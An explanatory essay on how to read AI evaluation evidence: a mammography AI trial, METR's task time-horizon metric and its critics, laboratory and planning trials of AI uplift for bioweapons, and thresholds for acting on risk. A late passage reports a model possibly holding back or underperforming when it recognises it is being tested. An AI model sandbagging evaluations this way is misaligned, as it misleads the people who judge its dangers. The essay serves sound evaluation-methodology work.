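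Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and did not cause more false alarms. The trial took place in working clinics with real patients, so nobody had to extrapolate the result from a benchmark. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

But finding a cancer is itself a surrogate for living longer or avoiding harsh treatment. The trial's main outcome was a step closer to these: the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because screening missed them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that using AI didn't lead to many more interval cancers, but it couldn't show that AI led to fewer.

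The headline figure, sensitivity, is the share of all cancers that screening caught. It rose from 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8% to 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%, but sensitivity can rise even if no woman avoids a later diagnosis. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93) = 78.4%, so extra detection alone accounts for more than two thirds of the increase.

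Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number diagnosed before the next screening (interval cancers) fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding them early may have helped those women a great deal. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Interval cancers of the more aggressive types fell from 59 to 43, which is encouraging, though chance could explain that difference too. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and finding out whether AI prevented any would take many more years of follow-up.

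## From short test tasks to long projects

Most benchmark tasks would take a person less than a day, but a lot of real work comes in projects that last weeks or months. To predict how an AI system will do on a project, we need to know how its success rate changes as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure for this called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

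### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

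For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability that the AI succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, which is t = 2^(α/β).

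Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 4.79 and β is 0.693. The 50% horizon is then 2^6.91, or about 120 minutes, and the odds halve every time the task length doubles:

| Task length in human time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
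| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR publishes both but gives no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

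The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human time, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Separate short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What else changes with length

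Because length works like an effect modifier here, a company could reweight METR's results to match the lengths of its own tasks if tasks of the same length were alike in every other way that matters. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, need little background knowledge, and involve no colleagues. Long tasks at work often have none of these advantages.

Suppose an AI completes 60% of day-long tasks that have clear goals and 20% of those that don't. If all of the test's day-long tasks have clear goals but only a tenth of the company's do, reweighting the test results by task length predicts 60% success on the company's day-long tasks, but the AI's actual success rate there is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

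METR looked for this kind of problem in its 2025 paper by rating every task of a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how its tasks differ from hard real ones. It notes, for example, that its test environments stay the same unless the AI changes them and that few of its tasks heavily penalize a single mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Those models are old now. Messier tasks may also be longer, so the 30% figure alone can't show how much of the difficulty came from messiness.

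The paper also used issues from METR's own code, which METR's engineers fixed 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors did. A task's length therefore depends on who does it. If those ratios held generally, a horizon of 10 hours measured by contractors' times would be between 33 minutes and 2 hours measured by the times of people who know the code. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

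### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and this trend has attracted more attention than any single estimate. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The paper therefore argued that its forecast of rapid progress would survive even a tenfold error, which would shift the trend by only about 3.3 doublings. In later work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

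Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. Expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one, so timing better-qualified people would shorten the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones. If an expert also needed a minute for a one-minute task, but only 4 hours for a task that METR lists at 16, with the gap growing steadily in between, a doubling time of four months would become five. Growth would be slower but still exponential.

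Some of Witkin's other evidence points the opposite way. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times recorded for short tasks are therefore too long as well. Correcting them would lower older models' time horizons most, which would make growth look faster.

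Witkin also objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task in its main set, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. METR's confidence intervals treat the resulting times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

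ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than METR's graph shows. Errors are therefore plausible in both directions, and the trend is much better supported than any single time-horizon estimate.

The choice of tasks can change the trend too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

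A gap between tests and real work that grows over time would be more serious. Suppose developers increasingly train their models on work that resembles the test, and the horizon on the test doubles every four months, growing eightfold in a year. If the test horizon was 5 times the horizon on real work at the start of the year and is 10 times it at the end, the horizon on real work has grown only fourfold, doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some reason to worry about this, because it found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers.

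### Can a few tasks move the curve?

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons that year fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published the topics of its tasks, and many in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

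The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours. METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and according to the post, Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in that field. If so, the estimate partly reflected a safety decision.

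The author also suspected that the logistic curve produces exponential growth almost automatically. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied by fitting a crude straight line to each model's results instead, and still found exponential growth. The employee argued that this happens because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' overall scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate.

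This is why a small rise in score can double the horizon. If a test's tasks run from one second to 18 hours, or about 16 doublings, with equally many tasks in each doubling, then each doubling contains 6.25% of the tasks. A model whose score rises from 70% to 75% has moved up by 0.8 doublings, so its horizon is about 1.7 times as long.

Exponential growth in the horizon therefore depends on measuring difficulty in human time. Human time is a reasonable measure, but equal steps on the graph aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. *General capability—and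 capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps don't represent equal gains on any existing measure of AI ability, including benchmark scores.

METR's staff answered the criticism of the curve well, but their answer to the criticism of the tasks was weaker. One of the 2025 paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons the horizon is overrated. To correct for targeted training, METR would have to test models on new kinds of tasks that developers had not prepared for, because no change to the formula can correct for it.

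### Beyond the longest test tasks

A test without long tasks does not meet the overlap requirement for claims about long projects. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human timings for only 5 of them and relies on estimates for the rest. The hardest take about 30 hours, so no task in the test is close to a project that would take one person a month.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Few tasks were left that the model usually failed, and METR needs such tasks to estimate the 50% horizon precisely.

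Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks that take around 12 hours, and the test has nothing longer. If the odds halve with each doubling of length, as in the table above, its horizon is 28 hours. If they halve only with every second doubling, it is 65 hours, and if they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 18. The estimate depends on the assumed slope, which can't be checked without longer tasks. In Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours.

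Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts, the usual number, would cost at least $32,000 for a single point on the graph. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR's evaluations of unreleased models have come to depend less on its own tests. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mostly on what Anthropic had told it and on one task, a contest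 to train a small language model quickly. Such evidence may be the best available, but outsiders can't check it as they could check METR's public data.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to the rate on the older tests, which suggests that the earlier growth didn't come only from models learning METR's particular tasks.

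METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks therefore shouldn't be applied to the parts of research that involve deciding what to study.

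### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. Naam's ratios imply that 80% horizons on the companies' internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to derive those estimates from Epoch's index of benchmark results, so they also contain some error.

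Part of the gap could come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an AI then has to succeed on 80/85 = 94% of the possible ones. For the invented model in the table, that cuts the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5, while the 50% horizon falls only from 120 minutes to 84. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. But impossible requests would explain all of a 33-fold gap only if they made up nearly a fifth of the total.

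Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. This is more direct evidence about the trend on real work than any correction to METR's timings, but it covers only one company over a few months. Staff may have given newer models harder work, which would make success rates rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly.

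### Long projects that agents have finished

People relying on the horizon have sometimes expected too little of agents. Cotra, who works at METR, points to agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and moved a large game to a new platform. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra thinks agents already had a horizon of over a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks in March 2026.

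Developers publicise the projects that work, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often agents fail at similar ones. They do show that an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks could complete some longer projects.

Cotra's explanation is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Two people can't usefully share the job of fixing one small bug, but a team can split a month's work into parts, and AI agents could do the same. If agents could reliably handle each part, the length of the whole project would matter much less.

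Whether this works depends heavily on how well mistakes can be found. Suppose a project has 20 parts and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each part right on each try. With one try per part and no way to find mistakes, the chance that all 20 are right is about one in a million. If automated tests catch every mistake and the agent can try each part up to five times, the chance of completing a part is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%, and the chance of finishing the project is 53%. With up to ten tries per part, the chance of finishing the project is 98%. A C compiler suits this approach well because one can run a program it has compiled and see whether the output is right.

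This calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, but GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, however often it tried. If one part of a project were like that, it would stop the whole project unless the agent found a way around it. Someone also has to divide the work and make sure the parts fit together. Cotra suspects that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

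## Trials of dangerous capabilities and the attackers they stand for

A company can measure how AI affects its programmers by running a trial with them, but a government that wants to know whether AI would help someone build a biological weapon can't recruit real attackers or let them complete one. Researchers instead ask students or professionals to stand in for attackers, and give them safe tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, seven dealt at least partly with this kind of misuse.

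### A target nobody can sample

The transport formula weights each kind of case by P*(z), its share in the target. A company can look up its mix of tasks, but nobody has a comparable record of attackers. Few people have ever tried to make a weapon of this kind, those who got furthest may have escaped notice, and next year's attackers may differ from past ones.

Overlap also fails. The largest laboratory trial so far excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so it has no results for trained biologists. Trials also can't knowingly include people who intend harm. A laboratory method works equally well whatever the user's motives, so this exclusion may matter less than it seems, but intent still affects how long people keep trying, what risks they take and whether they can ask a colleague for help. In a selection diagram, S would point to all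 of these, and also to the AI, because an attacker may use a different model from the one in the trial. Bounds and sensitivity analysis still work, but with this many unknowns the ranges will be wide.

Attackers also differ in what they gain from AI and what they can do with it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks practical skill. A group can pool its members' skills, and an insider can get past checks that would stop a stranger. A state already has experts, so its relative uplift may be small, but even a modest improvement could matter more because the state has the staff and laboratories to use it. The review therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

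### Average uplift and the rare capable user

Most trials report an average effect. If the danger comes from a few successes, a more useful quantity is the expected number of extra ones:

Σ_k N_k × (p¹_k − p⁰_k)

N_k is the number of people of kind k who try, and p⁰_k and p¹_k are their chances of success without and with AI. In an invented example, 990 novices and 10 trained people try. AI raises a novice's chance from 0% to 0.01% and a trained person's from 10% to 15%. The novices add about 0.1 expected successes and the trained people add 0.5. The trained people are 1% of the group but account for more than 80% of the added expected successes, although the average uplift over everyone is only 0.06 percentage points.

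Even a trial whose participants resemble the attackers could easily miss a dangerous effect. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. But if 50 attackers tried independently, the same rise would increase the chance that at least one succeeds from 39% to 64%.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that studies of novices measure the wrong thing, because experts will gain dangerous abilities first and matter more. The order seems right, since experts have fewer obstacles left. But experts may not always matter more, because there are so many more novices. In the invented example, AI would only have to raise a novice's chance by 0.05 percentage points for the two groups to add equally to the danger.

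### From virology questions to the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images as well as text. Later models have scored higher. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the test, against an expert average of 0.221, according to the report Anthropic published with the model in June 2026.

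*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. But the novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone, much like the volunteers in the British medical trial.

But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran a trial to find out whether the models' knowledge would help novices do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.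 Their five tasks modelled parts of constructing a virus, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, and the judges didn't know which participants had used AI.

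The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The secondary results look somewhat better for AI. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Chance could explain that difference. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a difference that chance would be less likely to produce. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

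Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had completed the step. Anyone who reaches a late step has normally completed the ones before it, so an early lead can persist for the rest of the task, and the 22 steps should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than no effect.

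### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial rules out a large absolute gain from AI, but not a large relative one. A standard calculation gives an interval for the difference of roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. That excludes a gain of 15 points, but not a doubling from 6.6% to about 13%.

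A gain of 15 points is what many people had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were biosecurity experts and virologists. These are the median forecasts for the main outcome:

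| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates because they greatly overestimated novices. But the ratio of their two forecasts, 1.33, nearly matches the pooled analysis's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much AI helps.

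Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the follow-up, the median was 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore treated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory as roughly a doubling of the real risk.

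That transport claim rests on judgement, because no data link novices' success in a trial to outbreaks. The forecasts also cover accidental releases, which may have little to do with what a novice can learn from a chatbot.

### Wrong advice and unskilled users

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that a lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. In one task, participants had to make a plan on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got past an early planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to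 use a plan that could have worked. The others often had unworkable plans because a model had given them wrong advice.

Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of the 29 who used a workable plan, so the practical work may have been less of a barrier than it first seemed. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got a good plan out of an unreliable model may also have been the better scientists. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

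Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture, but the interval includes a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Smaller trials and newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose results were more favourable to AI but which had only ten participants. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also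 helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do alone.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because uplift can't appear if most of the control group succeeds. The Active Site trial shows the opposite risk. If hardly anyone succeeds with AI either, a trial can't distinguish a useful tool from a useless one. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing the task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which helps with both problems.

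Amazon tested a much larger group, but only on written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to play fictional attackers and write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased model and others only the internet. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The researchers found material uplift for radiological plans but not for the other three kinds. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the criteria for material uplift when retested.

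Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have happened. Material uplift was defined as a rise of at least 10 points in the average rating, on a scale from 0% to 100%, which leaves out some changes that could matter. A model that raised the estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% would not have met this requirement, even though the estimate would have quadrupled.

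Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 used a much newer model and more skilled people, but the groups were very small. In one trial, seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked on planning tasks, and Anthropic reports significant uplift. In another, five teams that each included a biologist and a skilled AI user wrote plans for a biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also says the model gave more help to users with more expertise, which is a reason not to apply results from novices to trained attackers.

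In an exercise about protecting crops, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model can replace specialist knowledge on some tasks. But if all six teams had been equally good, two teams without a plant disease specialist would have taken the top two places by chance a fifth of the time. The exercise also can't measure uplift directly, because no group worked without AI. Graders only estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

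None of these newer trials repeats the Active Site design in a laboratory with 2026 models. They suggest that newer models help more with planning, especially when users are skilled, but they don't show how much of that help would carry over to the practical work.

### Problems inside the trials

Participants in a control group can easily cheat by using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, in which the control group probably can't get the drug. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, the group's success rate rises to 14%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. Active Site gave its control group laptops that blocked AI tools, and only four of the group's 76 members later reported using AI to help with the study. Some researchers let participants admit to cheating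 at the end of a trial without losing their pay.

The AI can also change during a trial, as it did in Google's trial in Sierra Leone. In Active Site's trial, the AI group got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result can't be attributed to any single model.

Readers often can't check for such problems, because developers and researchers keep many details secret for security or commercial reasons. Another interviewee complained that developers' reports may not even make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Three of the 16 studies covered by the interviews will probably never be published.

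### Too low or too high?

The differences between a trial and a real attack don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

| Feature of the trial | Likely error in the estimated danger |
|---|---|
| Participants are novices | Too low for trained attackers |
| Participants get little training with AI | Too low for practised users |
| Participants work alone for a few weeks | Too low for groups or people with more time |
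| The AI refuses dangerous requests | Too low for attackers who get around the safeguards |
| The AI has no safeguards | Too high for users of the public product |
| Tasks are safe and simplified, with equipment supplied | Too high |
| Participants work for pay | Unclear |
| The AI is older than the one attackers will use | Probably too low |

Trials handle safeguards differently. Active Site removed them, so its result is more relevant to people who can evade safeguards than to ordinary users. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that the public model still passed requests it considered dual-use (useful for both good and harm) to a different model, Opus 5. A biologist who tested Fable 5 through the public product would therefore partly be testing Opus 5.

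Safe tasks probably make success look easier than it would be in a real attempt. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, and its participants never had to combine the tasks into one project or hide their work. This clearly inflates both groups' success rates, but it could make the measured uplift either too high or too low. The measured uplift is too low if AI helps a lot with the parts the trial left out, and too high if AI doesn't help with them.

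Paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone who has devoted a year to a cause. They may also be more reliable than the average angry person with a vague plan, who is unpaid and may lose interest in a week. The bias therefore depends on which attackers the volunteers stand for. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples that existing models could already guide motivated users. Such examples show that the guidance is available, but not how often someone could follow it to the end. Active Site measured how often novices finish, but its participants did not have an attacker's motivation.

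Newer models will probably help attackers more than the mid-2025 ones did. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But the alternatives are improving too, so uplift may grow more slowly than attackers' overall ability.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. If it holds back, the test underestimates what it can do, and if it is more careful than usual, the test may make it look safer than it is. Anthropic saw that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards had some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but doubts that this changed its conclusions.

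Most of the table's entries are marked "too low", but the trials may still not underestimate the danger overall, because the errors can differ in size. If three gaps each halve the estimate of an attacker's chance of success and a fourth inflates it tenfold, the estimate is still too high. Nobody has measured the size of most of these errors, so the trials' results are better evidence about people like the participants than about any particular attacker.

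### Routes that nobody tested

A trial can cover only one or a few routes to an attack. An interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on the tested routes doesn't rule out uplift on others. An attacker has to complete every step of a route but can choose which route to take. If AI makes one route much easier, attackers may switch to it, a dangerous form of task substitution. The risk therefore depends more on the route where AI helps most than on the average route. If AI helped with only one route in ten, researchers who tested a single route at random would have a 90% chance of missing it.

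If Gupta and colleagues had tested only biological plans in Amazon's study, they would have found no material uplift and might have missed the radiological result. They tested all four kinds of plans, but only a few scenarios, each with a fixed target and budget.

Conversely, uplift at one step of a route can overstate uplift for the whole route. Suppose a route has two independent steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing one and a 1% chance of completing the other. If AI makes the easier step certain, a trial of that step alone would find a gain of 50 percentage points, but the chance of completing both steps would rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

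## Risk thresholds when the evidence comes from the lab

Developers run trials of dangerous capabilities partly because they have promised to act on the results. A risk threshold is a level of capability or uplift at which a developer or government commits to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Thresholds often describe what a model could do outside the lab. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic considered in February 2026 whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". The evidence for such decisions comes from test scores, small trials and staff surveys, so someone has to estimate what it implies about real-world use before comparing it with the threshold.

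Amazon's study of written attack plans defined material uplift as a rise of at least 10 points in experts' average rating, without separately estimating the effect on real attacks. Anyone with the ratings can check whether a model meets that definition. But the choice of 10 points still involves a judgment about how ratings relate to real attacks, and readers are less likely to notice that judgment than an explicit estimate.

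### The chance of exceeding a threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will restrict a model if its uplift in real use is 2 or more, meaning that it at least doubles people's output on some dangerous task. A trial measures an uplift of 1.4, with a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. If we know nothing else about the model, the distance to the threshold in standard errors is

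(ln 2 − ln 1.4) / 0.15 = 0.357 / 0.15 = 2.4

and the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 1%.

That allows for sampling error but assumes that uplift is the same in the trial and in the target. Suppose the two differ by a transport error with a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts them within a factor of 1.5 of each other about two thirds of the time. This is larger than the 0.22 and 0.31 borrowed for METR's coding trial because those values describe differences between similar trials, and going from paid volunteers to attackers is a bigger change. If the errors are independent, the total is √(0.15² + 0.4²) = 0.43. The threshold is then 0.83 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about 20%.

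A larger trial would hardly help, because removing the sampling error completely would only reduce the chance from 20% to 19%. Halving the transport error would reduce it to 8%. Researchers should therefore spend any extra money on participants and tasks closer to the target, at least once a trial is this precise. Many trials are less precise, including the Boston trial of novices in a biology laboratory, where the standard error was roughly 0.6 on this scale.

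The weak point of the calculation is the transport error of 0.4, which nobody has measured for attackers. An error of 0.2 gives a chance of 8% and an error of 0.8 gives 33%, and the trial can't show which is right.

### What each mistake would cost

Whether 20% is high enough to act on depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If F is the cost of restricting a model that is below the threshold, M is the cost of missing one that is above it, and p is the chance that it is above, then restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

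p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act once the chance (p) that true uplift is more than twofold reaches 20%. This happens at a measured uplift of 2 × e^(−zs), where s is the standard deviation of the total error in log uplift and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a chance of p in the upper tail.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance exceeds | Measured uplift at which to act, sampling error only | The same, with transport error |
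|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.65 | 1.16 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.41 | 0.74 |

The safety margin is the gap between 2 and the figures in the last two columns. It should grow with the transport error, which is much larger for a trial of students who stand in for terrorists than for a trial in the company that will use the tool. A fixed margin, such as always acting at 1.7, would ignore this difference.

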